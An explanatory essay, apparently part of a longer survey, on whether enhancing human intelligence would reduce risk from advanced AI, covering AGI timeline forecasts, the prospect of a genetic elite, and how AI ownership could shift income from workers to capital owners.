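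These trials mostly measured learning over minutes or weeks, which is different from losing a skill after years of practice. The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from colonoscopy. After hospitals introduced AI that highlights possible growths, experienced doctors working without it found growths in 22.4 percent of procedures, down from 28.4 percent before. Because the study only compared results before and after, some other change may explain the drop. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls the study contested and aviation the better-established case. Pilots who rely on automation keep most of their manual skills but get worse at tracking the situation and diagnosing problems, which people who supervise AI systems also need to do.

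AI can also make people more capable. In 2025 Greg Kestin and colleagues at Harvard reported a trial in which physics students learned more in less time from a specially designed AI tutor than from an active-learning class on the same material. The tutor guided them through each step rather than just giving them solutions. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that giving people feedback on how they used an AI assistant led them to delegate less of their thinking to it.

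Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen hoped people could learn new ways to think from AI, as mathematicians did when Descartes showed them how to turn geometry into algebra. Their essay *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (2017) builds on Engelbart's idea of augmenting intellect and contrasts this deeper kind of enhancement with handing a problem to a machine. One of its examples is a tool for designing typefaces, based on a neural network trained on more than 50,000 fonts. When a user makes a letter A bolder, the tool lowers the crossbar, which keeps the space above it open. Professional designers do this too, but nobody had programmed the rule. A beginner who played with the tool for long enough might absorb the rule and then draw better letters with a pencil. Carter and Nielsen built prototypes but did not run a trial to test this.

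## Would more intelligent people make advanced AI safer?

Some AI safety researchers want to make people more intelligent before anyone builds machines far more capable than humans. They hope enhanced people could solve alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend, even when it is too capable for them to check or correct. Nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. But more intelligent people might also build a dangerous system sooner, and most of the people who would be enhanced have not been born.

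### Bostrom's case for enhancing people first

Bostrom accepts that enhancement would bring superintelligent machines sooner, because more intelligent people would make faster progress in computer science. He still judged in The Conversation that it would be better on balance for "a more competent breed of human" to oversee the transition, even if it came somewhat earlier.

Bostrom's 2014 book explains why an earlier arrival of superintelligence need not be worse. It distinguishes state risks, which grow with time, from step risks, which come from making a particular transition. Asteroids are a state risk, and a century of exposure to them is ten times as dangerous as a decade. The size of a step risk depends on how well prepared people are when they make the transition. Bostrom treats the arrival of superintelligence mainly as a step risk.

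Whether enhancement would leave people better prepared depends on whether it speeds up safety research more than AI development. Suppose, using invented figures, that at the present pace developers will build a superintelligent machine in 20 years and safety researchers will need 25 years to learn to control it. If enhancement makes both groups 25 percent faster, the machine arrives after 16 years and the solution after 20, which is still too late. Now suppose enhancement doubles the speed of hard thinking but doesn't speed up building data centres or running experiments. If thinking takes up a fifth of the developers' time and four-fifths of the safety researchers' time, the machine arrives after 18 years and the solution after 15.

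Bostrom expected something like the second case. Developers can improve AI by trial and error, but people have to learn to control a superintelligent machine before they have one to experiment on. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a seminar outline of the book, relates this to his principle that people should delay dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Enhancement is hard to classify under that principle because it is one path to superintelligence but could also help people control it.

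### Why Yudkowsky and Benson-Tilsen favour enhancement

Yudkowsky thinks alignment may be too hard for today's scientists to solve in time. One alternative to making people smarter is to have AI systems do the research. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI able to solve a problem that defeats the best human researchers would be capable enough to be dangerous. It also argues that nobody could check whether the AI's solution was safe. Enhanced people would at least start with human motives.

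In 2023 he said that a sane planet would shut down AI development and work on human intelligence instead, and that he did not expect this to happen. He has never presented enhancement as a way to win a race against AI companies.

Benson-Tilsen makes a fuller case in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (HIA is human intelligence amplification). He admits that he partly defers to Yudkowsky, so their agreement is not independent support. He also uses the reversal test, which Bostrom helped devise. Few people think that making everyone less intelligent would reduce the risk from AI. It would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were exactly the safest, so raising it would probably help.

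The reversal test is weaker here than it looks. People who were much less intelligent could not build advanced AI, so lowering intelligence far enough would remove this risk. The present level of intelligence might also be special, because laws and institutions have adapted to people as they are.

Benson-Tilsen's argument about ideas is better. He thinks far more AI designs would be disastrous than beneficial, just as most ways of cutting a patient would injure rather than heal, which is why surgery takes detailed knowledge of where and how to cut. People who only want a powerful AI can keep trying until something works. But people who want a safe one may get only one attempt, so they depend more on understanding the problem in advance, which is where intelligence should help most.

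He also thinks more intelligent developers might refuse to build the most dangerous systems. A person who understands how HIV spreads will flinch from a used needle even though the virus is invisible, and a developer who understood AI as clearly might feel the same fear. Benson-Tilsen concedes that clever people can deceive themselves, but he expects this to get harder as a danger becomes more vivid. A project's staff would also find it harder to dismiss warnings against their work if the warnings came from many people who were clearly more capable than today's developers.

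His remaining hope is that millions of geniuses would cure diseases and invent useful things, leaving less reason to take risks with AI. Companies might still think the risks are worth taking, since they can copy an AI system in minutes and own what it produces.

### How enhancement could increase the danger

Benson-Tilsen also published the opposing case, in January 2026. *HIA and X-risk part 2* lists every reason he could think of why enhancement might make AI more dangerous. He does not believe all of them, but he says some give him pause.

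He divides AI research into "Red" and "Blue". Red research applies methods that already work on a huge scale, so it needs money and large data centres. Blue research looks for new methods and may need only ordinary computers. Enhancement would directly speed up Blue research more than Red, because a shortage of ideas limits Blue research more. Governments would also struggle to regulate Blue research, since there may be no large data centre to find.

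This is a serious problem for Bostrom's argument. If thinking took up four-fifths of the developers' time in the earlier example, as it does for the safety researchers, the machine would arrive after 12 years, three years before anyone could control it.

Red research would also benefit from recruiting enhanced people. AI companies already attract many talented researchers despite public warnings about the risk, and their salaries may also attract children who grow up hearing the same warnings.

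Alignment may also be harder than capabilities research to speed up by adding talented people. Hundreds of teams can work on making AI more capable in parallel, see what works and combine the results. *HIA and X-risk part 2* argues that alignment researchers often have to understand why earlier approaches fail before they can make a useful start on the next, and that many of the hardest problems will appear only in systems that do not exist yet.

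Regulation depends even less on exceptional intelligence. Campaigners have to explain the danger, legislators need time to understand it, and governments have to negotiate. Most of the people involved are already adults, so they would not benefit from genetic enhancement. Developers could therefore get faster while the people trying to restrain them did not.

Enhancement could change values as well as ability. Parents willing to use a controversial technology might be unusually ready to ignore other warnings, and might bring up their children to do the same. Children persecuted for being enhanced might turn against society. People used to being the cleverest person in any group might become too confident to take advice. These are guesses, and Herasight's findings on siblings' neuroticism and friendships are weak evidence against them. But those findings concern ordinary differences between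 siblings, and may not generalize well to people who gained 50 IQ points from enhancement.

The prospect of enhanced people could cause problems before any of them grew up, because AI developers might rush to finish before these more capable rivals could replace or restrain them. *Existential risk of misaligned intelligence augmentation* describes a similar pressure among groups developing enhancement, in which even a well-meaning group may take shortcuts to stay ahead of one it distrusts.

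Benson-Tilsen answers in part 1 that a society that steers its most capable people into dangerous work has a deep problem, and that fixing it will take intelligence. That may be true in the long run, but it is not very reassuring if enhanced people join AI companies before they reform society.

### Ability without wisdom

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu made a broader argument in *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement and the Urgent Imperative to Enhance the Moral Character of Humanity* (2008). It is easier to do great harm than great good. One person with a weapon can kill many people in minutes, but hardly anyone can save as many in the same time. As knowledge spreads, more people become able to cause a catastrophe, and it takes only one who is willing. Cognitive enhancement would increase the number who are able without making any of them less willing.

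Suppose, for illustration, that only people with an IQ above 145 could make a deadly virus, and that one in 100,000 of them would want to release it. In the earlier hypothetical country of 10 million adults, raising everyone's IQ by 3 points would increase the number who could make the virus from about 13,500 to about 25,600. The chance that at least one of them would want to release it would rise from about 13 percent to about 23 percent. The country would also have more people able to design vaccines, but a vaccine may come too late for the first victims.

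Persson and Savulescu concluded that there was an urgent need for research into moral enhancement, meaning treatments or training that make people more just and altruistic. The bioethicist Elizabeth Fenton replied that finding such treatments would require the scientific progress they feared. The philosopher John Harris thought that better reasoning and education were the best ways to improve conduct, and that making people unable to do wrong would take away their freedom.

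A commenter on *New cause area human intelligence amplification* proposed, as a compromise, that a charity offer free cognitive enhancement only to people who also accept moral enhancement. The commenter acknowledged that it is difficult to decide what counts as a moral improvement. There is also no established treatment to offer.

Better motives would not remove the risk from AI, because a well-meaning developer can misjudge whether a system is safe. *HIA and X-risk part 2* therefore raises concerns about wisdom as well as kindness. A three-year-old who suddenly gained an adult's strength would be dangerous unless they also gained an adult's self-control. Enhancement is likely to create a similar imbalance by raising intelligence more than wisdom, since researchers can select only for what they can measure, and they have IQ tests but no accepted test of wisdom.

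Another commenter on the essay thought the clever people already alive were evidence against enhancement. If IQs worldwide followed the standard bell curve, about 11 million people would score above 145, yet almost none of them work on the risk from AI. (The true number is probably lower, because average scores differ between countries.) Benson-Tilsen replied that good strategic judgement takes both high intelligence and other traits that are poorly understood. If so, raising IQ would still help the people who had those traits. The commenter's evidence is a good reason not to assume that a cleverer generation would choose to work on safety, but it is not decisive, since most able people chose their careers before AI looked dangerous.

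### Many small gains or a few large ones?

People who want to use enhancement to reduce AI risk disagree about how much would be needed. Small gains are easier to achieve, and embryo selection may already provide them. Benson-Tilsen prefers to work on strong methods, which in these essays means gains of roughly 30 to 50 IQ points, far below the 7-SD benchmark he uses elsewhere. He thinks each extra point is worth more at the top of the range, and that most weak methods don't lead to strong ones, just as taking more caffeine doesn't make it a stronger enhancer.

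The two approaches would also produce different mixtures of people. The table applies each approach to the country of 10 million adults, assuming that the people who use it are a random sample.

| | Adults above IQ 130 | Adults above IQ 160 |
|---|---|---|
| No enhancement | 227,500 | 317 |
| 10 percent of people gain 7.5 points | 271,600 | 518 |
| 1 percent of people gain 45 points | 309,400 | 16,200 |

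The weak method adds about 220 people above IQ 130 for every one it adds above 160, while the strong method's ratio is about five to one. If, as *HIA and X-risk part 2* suggests, many fairly able people can help make AI more capable but only a few exceptional ones can make progress on alignment, a weak method would mostly provide more workers for AI companies.

Nobody knows whether alignment needs people that exceptional, or whether even they could solve it. One commenter on the essay thought an average gain of 20 or 30 points might make a significant difference, because humans are only just intelligent enough to have advanced technology. Weak methods could also attract money and public support for stronger ones.

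### When could enhanced researchers start work?

AI forecasts vary widely, partly because forecasters mean different things by artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, predicts when AI will reach several milestones on the way to AGI. One is the "automated coder", reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. In April 2026, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

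The website Metaculus combines volunteers' predictions of when two kinds of general AI will arrive. The weaker kind has to pass a short list of tests, including a video game and a school exam. The stronger has to do more, such as assemble a model car from instructions. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, but its definition is more demanding, because the AI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

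| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| Automated coder (Kokotajlo's median, April 2026) | Mid-2028 |
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus, July 2026) | August 2028 |
| First general AI system (Metaculus, July 2026) | October 2032 |
| First children chosen by polygenic score turn 25 | About 2045 |
| AGI, if it comes before 2100 (Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters) | 2047 |
| AGI, if it comes before 2100 (Forecasting Research Institute's experts) | 2050 |
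| Children from embryos chosen in late 2026 turn 25 | 2052 |
| First strongly amplified people turn 25, on an optimistic schedule | 2057 to 2062 |

The last row relies on an estimate from Benson-Tilsen's reply to a commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2*. He thought researchers with $200 million to $1 billion could plausibly develop strong genetic methods in 5 to 10 years. The commenter had guessed about 50 years, because cautious regulators would probably want one lightly modified generation to grow up safely before allowing larger changes. The shorter estimate looks very optimistic given the safety problems with making human eggs from stem cells and editing embryos.

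The Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, and the experts' median probability of that was 80 percent. Half of that is a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050, which leaves about a 60 percent chance that it comes later or not this century. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from two questions, but it leaves more room for enhancement than the 2050 median alone would. However, the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. An AI system could also become dangerous before it outperformed strong professionals in every occupation.

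Even on late forecasts, the people in the table would need time to do the work. If strongly amplified researchers began in 2057 and took ten years to solve alignment, they would finish in 2067. The first selected children will be ready earlier, in about 2045, but there are very few of them and their expected advantage is only a few IQ points.

### Late AI, a long slowdown or a method for adults

Benson-Tilsen thinks AGI has a substantial chance of arriving within ten years and a substantial chance of taking many decades. His case for starting now depends on the second possibility. If AGI had a 1 percent chance of arriving in each year from 2057 to 2066, bringing strong amplification forward from 2067 to 2057 would add 10 percentage points to the chance that amplified people grow up before AGI arrives. That could justify a research programme, though it would not help anyone who faces dangerous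 AI in the 2030s.

Deliberately slowing AI research could provide more time than the forecasts predict. Kokotajlo advocates a slowdown in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox. His "Plan A" is a deal between the United States and China, perhaps in 2028 or 2029, whose first principle is to "buy time". AI research would continue to progress every year, but without an intelligence explosion. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so an American slowdown would also slow China.

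Genetic enhancement would help only if AI development slowed drastically. If developers would otherwise build general AI in 2032, delaying it until 2067 would stretch six years of expected progress over 41, about a seventh of the normal pace. Governments would have to maintain the slowdown through many elections while computers grew cheaper and more people became able to break the agreement. Today's safety researchers, by contrast, could make use of even one extra year.

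The slowdowns under discussion in 2026 are much shorter or less definite. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which calls for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Later that month, President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

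If an enhancement method worked in adults, a trained alignment researcher could be enhanced and back at work on the same problem within months. In the comments on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen says possible methods include brain implants and signalling molecules that might work by helping an adult brain learn as quickly as a child's. But no drug or implant has yet greatly raised general intelligence in healthy adults, and one strong enough to do so might also change a person's values.

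Such a method would still have to arrive soon. If someone discovered a suitable drug in 2030 and tested it for five years, researchers could start taking it in 2035. That would be three years after Metaculus's median date for the first general AI system and 15 years before the Forecasting Research Institute's expert median.

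## Would unequal access to enhancement create a lasting elite?

To become a ruling class, enhanced people would have to turn their ability into income, property or public office, and then pass their position on to their children. Studies of ordinary differences in ability give a rough idea of how easily people do this.

### From ability to income, wealth and office

In the United States, IQ is more clearly linked to income than to wealth. *Do you have to be smart to be rich?* (Zagorsky, 2007) found that each extra IQ point went with $234 to $616 more income a year, so a 30-point difference would be worth about $7,000 to $18,500. It found no statistically clear link between IQ and wealth. The data came from 7,403 people, and 6 percent of those with IQs above 125 had maxed out a credit card (Ohio State University, *You Don't Have To Be Smart To Be Rich, Study Finds*, 2007). Zagorsky suspected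 that more intelligent people save less of what they earn.

He compared people in similar circumstances, which may hide part of the link between ability and wealth. If able people become wealthy by getting degrees and well-paid jobs, comparing people with similar degrees and jobs will miss that part. Girshina (2019) used Swedish records of people's assets and debts, and found that education has a large and lasting effect on net worth, even when siblings are compared.

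Sibling comparisons also show how much family background matters. Murray, in *IQ and Income Inequality in a Sample of Sibling Pairs*, cites an analysis by Sanders Korenman and Christopher Winship, which found that test scores mostly had about the same effects between siblings as in the whole population. Newer genetic evidence suggests a larger role for family background. Kweon, Burik and colleagues (2025), in *Associations between common genetic variants and income*, built a polygenic score for income from data on more than 600,000 people. Among siblings in UK Biobank, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 12.3 percent more household income, but accounting for the parents' genes cut that association by about half.

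Kweon and colleagues also removed the genetic influences that income shares with education. The remaining genetic influences on income had almost no correlation with cognitive performance (0.03, compared with 0.63 before). This suggests that ability raises income mainly by helping people through school and university, so an enhanced child would gain less in a country where degrees pay less. Norway, which has the lowest financial return to a degree in the OECD, had a weaker genetic link between education and income than the other countries in the study.

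Researchers disagree about whether cognitive ability keeps rising with income among the highest earners. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, studied 59,000 Swedish men who had taken a military test. Average ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at 1 SD above the mean. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them. Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024) quotes a study of Finland and Norway by Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö, which found that ability rose most steeply among the highest earners. Because these countries are similar, neither pattern should count as a general rule.

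Ability helps people into public office, but once someone is able enough to be a serious candidate, success seems to depend on other things. In 2017 Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues reported that Swedish politicians had scored above average on the military test. But Linköping University (2023) notes that differences in prestige among accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to ability.

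### Does a nation's average matter more?

The economist Garett Jones thinks studies of individual pay miss most of the value of intelligence. In *National IQ and National Productivity* (2011), he reports that 15 extra IQ points are associated with about 15 percent higher wages within a country, but with 150 percent higher productivity between countries. He attributes the gap to how much of an able person's contribution benefits other people. More intelligent people tend to save more, which pays for machinery, and they cooperate more in experimental games. Jones also thinks they vote for better economic policies.

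He adds that some products are worthless if anyone makes a mistake. If ten workers each do one step and each gets it right 95 percent of the time, 60 percent of the products will work. Raising one worker's success rate to 97 percent increases the share of working products to only 61 percent, while raising all ten workers' rates to 97 percent increases it to 74 percent.

The mechanisms are plausible, but the figure of 150 percent is weak evidence for them. Much of Jones's data came from the psychologist Richard Lynn, whose national IQ estimates Sear (2023) calls scientifically flawed. As an example of their use, Jones cited a paper linking national IQ to infectious disease. Retraction Watch's *Do some IQ data need a ‘public health warning?’* (2024) reports that the journal has since retracted that paper because of problems with the IQ data.

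Better data do not settle the matter, because prosperity also raises test scores by paying for schools, food and clean water. The economists Eric Hanushek and Dennis Kimko used mathematics and science tests and found a similar gap between national and individual effects. Jones's *Hive Mind* quotes their warning that comparisons between countries seem to overstate how much test scores cause growth. The true effect of raising a nation's average is probably between Jones's two figures. If it is well above the lower one, enhanced people would keep only part of what they added.

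### The fear of a hereditary class

The best-known warning about genetic classes came from the Princeton biologist Lee Silver. In *Remaking Eden* (1997), he imagined an America of 2350 in which a tenth of the population, the "GenRich", carry artificial genes that their ancestors bought. The GenRich run business, the media and research, while the rest, the "Naturals", do low-paid service work. The two groups stop marrying each other and eventually become separate species.

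The political scientist Francis Fukuyama was more worried about equal rights. He argued in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that people grant each other equal rights because they believe they share a human nature, and that enhancement could destroy that belief. He thought governments should forbid enhancement. If it proved too attractive to forbid, he expected pressure to use the same technology to raise people at the bottom.

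Critics of today's companies make a more modest claim. The opinion piece in Live Science argues that embryo selection will "tilt social competition even further in favor of those already ahead", and names Sam Altman and Elon Musk among the companies' clients. Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, worries about pressure on parents. In 2025, Nucleus put up posters in the New York subway with slogans such as "Have a smarter baby". A parent who believes other families are buying an advantage may feel obliged to buy it too. Gordon and Seth (2024) raise the same worry about brain implants in *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement*.

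### Would prices fall, and would states pay?

The philosopher Allen Buchanan has replied to these fears at length. In *From Chance to Choice* (2000), he and three co-authors argued that justice might require a society to offer some genetic improvements to everyone. His later book *Beyond Humanity?* (2011) compares enhancement with literacy and mobile phones, which began with a privileged few and then spread. Governments pay for schools and vaccinations partly because healthy, educated citizens produce more, and Buchanan expected that governments would have the same reason to subsidise a safe enhancement.

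The price of sequencing a human genome fell from about $100 million in 2001 to about $500 in 2022. The price of IVF has not fallen in the same way, because IVF still needs doctors, nurses and skilled laboratory staff. A cycle in the United States typically costs $15,000 to $20,000, and many couples need more than one.

A rough calculation shows how large a subsidy a government could recover in extra tax. If each IQ point adds 1 percent to earnings, a 7-point gain would be worth about $4,000 a year to someone on the median US full-time wage of 2021. Over a 40-year career starting at 25, the extra earnings would be worth about $44,000 at birth, discounted at 3 percent a year. A government that collected a quarter of that in tax would get back about $11,000. This would just cover the roughly $10,000 that one Nucleus customer paid for testing, but not IVF for couples who could conceive without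 it. The case for a subsidy would be stronger if Jones is right about the benefits to other people, and weaker if enhanced people mostly took good jobs from others.

Free access would not produce equal gains either, because current scores are less accurate for people without European ancestry.

Competition between countries could persuade governments to pay more for enhancement. Bostrom predicted in his 2014 book that once one country had visible results, others would fear falling behind in science, business and war. However, in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years.

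### What 2.8 percent of births could change

IVF accounts for about 2.8 percent of births in the United States. The expected gain from choosing the best of ten embryos is 7 IQ points. If every IVF child gained that much, the average for their generation would rise by 0.028 × 7, or about 0.2 points. This estimate is generous, since many couples have far fewer than ten embryos and most would not choose by intelligence alone.

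The World Economic Forum's *Why your nation's IQ matters more than your own* (2015) reports Jones's figures, in which each IQ point is associated with 1 percent more income within a country and 6 percent more between countries. A rise of 0.2 points would add between 0.2 and 1.2 percent to national income, but the higher figure assumes that the link between IQ and income across countries is entirely causal.

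As in the earlier examples, the effect is larger at the top of the range. The table assumes that the children would have averaged 100 without selection.

| IQ above | Share of other children | Share of selected children | Selected children as a share of all children at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 2.3% | 6.3% | 7% |
| 145 | 0.13% | 0.57% | 11% |
| 160 | 0.003% | 0.021% | 16% |

Parents who can afford IVF are richer and better educated than average. If their children would have averaged an IQ of 105 without selection, selection would raise these children's share of the people above 145 from about 8 percent to about 23 percent, though they make up only one in 36 births. Most people above 145 would still come from ordinary births, and the Swedish results suggest that many of the highest earners would not be above 145.

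A much stronger method would change this. If the same 2.8 percent of children gained 45 points, they would make up about 99 percent of everyone above 160. Silver's fear is therefore far more realistic for strong amplification than for anything companies now sell. (All these figures assume that scores follow a bell curve far from the mean, where there are few people to check it against.)

### Why ability is harder to accumulate than property

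A person can't sell their intelligence, leave it to a chosen child or put it in a trust. A surgeon who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years has 80,000 working hours, however able she is, and she can't be copied as software can. A share portfolio, by contrast, can keep growing after its owner dies.

A genetic advantage also shrinks when enhanced people have children with average partners. Each parent passes on half of their genes, so a 7-point genetic advantage becomes 3.5 points, on average, in the children. The table shows how much the inherited advantage depends on whom enhanced people marry and whether they use selection again. The table doesn't account for improvements in the scores or for the genetic variation that each round of selection uses up.

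| What the family does | First generation | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selects once, then has average partners | 7 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Selects every time, with average partners | 7 | 10.5 | 12.3 | 13.1 |
| Selects every time, with equally enhanced partners | 7 | 14 | 21 | 28 |

Only the last family's advantage keeps growing, and at 25 years a generation it would take about 175 years to gain 45 points. Seven generations of its children would also have to marry within the group. Natural advantages fade faster than the table suggests, because they are only partly genetic. In Swedish military tests, the scores of fathers and sons correlate at about 0.35, so fathers who score 15 points above average have sons who average about 5 points above it.

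Enhanced people would also have their own aims. A child whose parents paid for enhancement in the hope of a banking career may become a cellist instead, or a politician who supports higher taxes on bankers. A government that funded enhancement could not stop its best scientists from moving abroad. Thousands of enhanced people would have no particular reason to act together, since they would compete with each other for the same jobs and political offices.

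These limits would not stop rich families from staying rich. An enhanced person can turn high earnings into property and leave it to children who don't inherit the full genetic advantage, and wealthy parents can add private schooling and social connections. But with gains of about 7 points, the families most likely to buy embryo selection would mostly have kept their position without it. A separate enhanced class would require much larger gains and a way to keep others from getting them.

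### Law and opinion in three countries

American parents are far freer than parents in Britain or China to choose an embryo by its predicted IQ, but they pay more of the cost themselves.

| | Choosing an embryo by predicted IQ | Implanting an edited embryo | Paying for IVF |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No federal law forbids it | Congress stops the drug regulator from considering applications | Mostly patients, with insurance cover in some states |
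| Britain | Illegal for clinics | Illegal | The health service pays for some cycles |
| China | Clinics may test embryos only for medical reasons | A crime since 2021 | Public insurance covers part of the cost |

A ban can make access more unequal. In December 2025 The Guardian reported that some British patients had asked their clinics for their embryos' raw genetic data and sent it to Herasight in the United States for ranking. British clinics are not allowed to choose an embryo based on that ranking, but patients with enough money and knowledge can still find out which embryo scores highest.

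Polls in the United States, Britain and China show more support for preventing disease than for raising intelligence. *Iterated embryo selection*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists older surveys in which between 13 and 28 percent of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence. In a 2023 American survey by Michelle Meyer and colleagues, 38 percent said they would probably use free embryo screening to improve a child's chance of getting into a top college. In a 2022 British poll, about a fifth of adults supported editing embryos to choose traits such as intelligence or eye colour, compared with 38 percent of people aged 16 to 24. In a 2018 Chinese survey, most people supported editing embryos to prevent disease but opposed doing it for intelligence.

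Shulman and Bostrom expect opinion to change if the technology works. Approval of IVF was similarly low before the first IVF baby, Louise Brown, was born in 1978, and rose sharply afterwards. People could see at once that she was healthy, but there won't be convincing evidence of a gain in IQ until large groups of selected children are old enough to take tests.

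## Who controls resources when capability can be owned and copied?

An enhanced person owns her ability, no matter who paid for it, and she can refuse a job or resign. Skilled workers have sometimes used this freedom to change what their employer does. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage, a few resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract.

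An AI system is capital, meaning property used to produce things, like a lorry or a factory. Its owner keeps whatever it earns beyond its running costs, and can run more copies of the system by duplicating a file and buying more servers. A model may refuse some requests, but usually because its developer trained it to, and the developer can retrain it to comply.

Owning such a system does not guarantee a large profit. If ten companies have equally good ones, they will compete until the price is close to the cost of running them, and customers will get most of the benefit. Who gains from AI therefore depends on how many people own it and whether anyone still needs to hire workers.

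### Dividing output between workers and owners

The labour share is the part of national income paid for work. A simple production function shows what happens to it when machines can replace workers completely:

Y = K^0.4 × (L + M)^0.6

Y is output, K is physical capital such as buildings and equipment, L is the number of workers, and M is the work that AI systems do, counted in workers. Adding L and M means that an employer does not care which of the two does a job. The power of 0.6 means that work of both kinds earns 60 percent of income. If competition sets the wage at what one more worker would add to output, then:

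labour share = 0.6 × L / (L + M)

Suppose a town has 100 workers and produces $10 million a year. Without AI, each worker earns $60,000 and the owners of capital share the other $4 million. Then AI systems arrive that can do the work of 300 people.

| | Output | Wage | Labour share | Owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $10.0 million | $60,000 | 60% | $4.0 million |
| AI, same physical capital | $23.0 million | $34,500 | 15% | $19.5 million |
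| AI, 4 times the physical capital | $40.0 million | $60,000 | 15% | $34.0 million |
| AI, 8 times the physical capital | $52.8 million | $79,200 | 15% | $44.9 million |

The labour share falls to 15 percent in all three cases with AI, but the wage can fall, stay the same or rise. If AI systems did the work of 9,900 people, the labour share would be 0.6 percent.

### When wages rise

In this model, AI raises wages only if physical capital grows faster than the total amount of work. The town now does four times as much work as before, so it needs more than four times as many buildings and machines for wages to rise.

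Wages can also rise because AI is an imperfect substitute for people. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily employers can replace one with the other, and in the town it is infinite. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) considers lower values. More AI reduces the labour share if the elasticity is above 1, but it reduces wages only above a higher threshold. If physical capital receives a third of income, that threshold is 3, so between 1 and 3 workers earn more while their share of income shrinks. With the paper's baseline values, 10 percent more AI capital raises output by about 1.4 percent and wages by about 0.35 percent, and the labour share falls from 53 percent to about 52.5 percent.

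When the elasticity of substitution between AI and people is below 1, production requires both. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares a world in which people must still do some essential tasks with one in which AI can do them all. In the first, the human tasks limit total output, so employers pay well for them. AI's share of income may rise for a while, but workers eventually recover a large share. In the second, production no longer requires people, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. Nobody knows whether AI will reach that stage. The software developers who wrote 17 times as much code but released only 1.3 times as many products were clearly still in the first world.

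The average wage can rise while some workers suffer large losses. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) distinguishes workers whom AI can replace from workers whose jobs it complements. An employer won't pay the first group more than an AI system would cost, so that group's wages fall as AI gets cheaper, while the second group's wages rise throughout.

### Could a few families end up owning nearly everything?

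A technology that raises total output can leave everyone better off if the winners compensate the losers. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2019), Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argue that this may never happen. In the town with AI and no extra physical capital, workers lose about $2.6 million and owners gain $15.5 million. The owners could compensate the workers in full and still be about $13 million ahead, but the market doesn't require them to.

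Korinek and Stiglitz similarly worried that if human enhancement let people buy higher intelligence, the rich might become far more productive than everyone else.

Automation can widen wealth gaps well before it replaces all workers. In a model by Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2019), it raises the return on savings, which most benefits people who already own a lot, and it may leave wages at the bottom stagnant.

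*Capital in the 22nd Century*, by the economist Trammell and the podcaster Patel, extends this reasoning to full automation. The title refers to a 2013 book by the economist Thomas Piketty, who argued that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. A third hammer is little use to someone with two hands, so as owners accumulated machines, each machine earned less and workers earned more. Robots that could use the extra hammers would remove this check on inequality.

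The Gini coefficient measures inequality and is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the figure for income would rise to about 0.75. The real figure would probably be higher, because poorer Americans hold much of their wealth in their homes, which don't help to build robots. The richest 1 percent own 54 percent of the publicly traded shares that households hold, while the poorest half own 1 percent.

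Small differences in returns would then widen the gap. If one fortune grows by 12 percent a year and another by 10 percent, the first will grow about 2.5 times as much over 50 years. Large investors can also buy into private companies that are closed to most savers, and these companies' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. Poor countries would lose their usual way of catching up, importing equipment for workers who have too little of it. Trammell and Patel conclude that a high, progressive and global tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme.

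Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share may rise a long way, perhaps to 70 or 80 percent, but doubts that it will reach 100 percent. Unless people become completely worthless as workers, reaching 100 percent would require capital to grow without limit, and owners will keep investing only while it pays. If AI chips lose 30 percent of their value each year and savers want a 3 percent return, a new chip has to earn 33 percent a year, however many chips already exist. Rapid progress raises the required return because it makes chips obsolete sooner.

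Albrecht also argues that a capital tax would hurt workers. If owners respond by investing less, workers have less equipment and earn lower wages. A global agreement would stop owners from moving their money abroad, but not from spending it instead of investing it.

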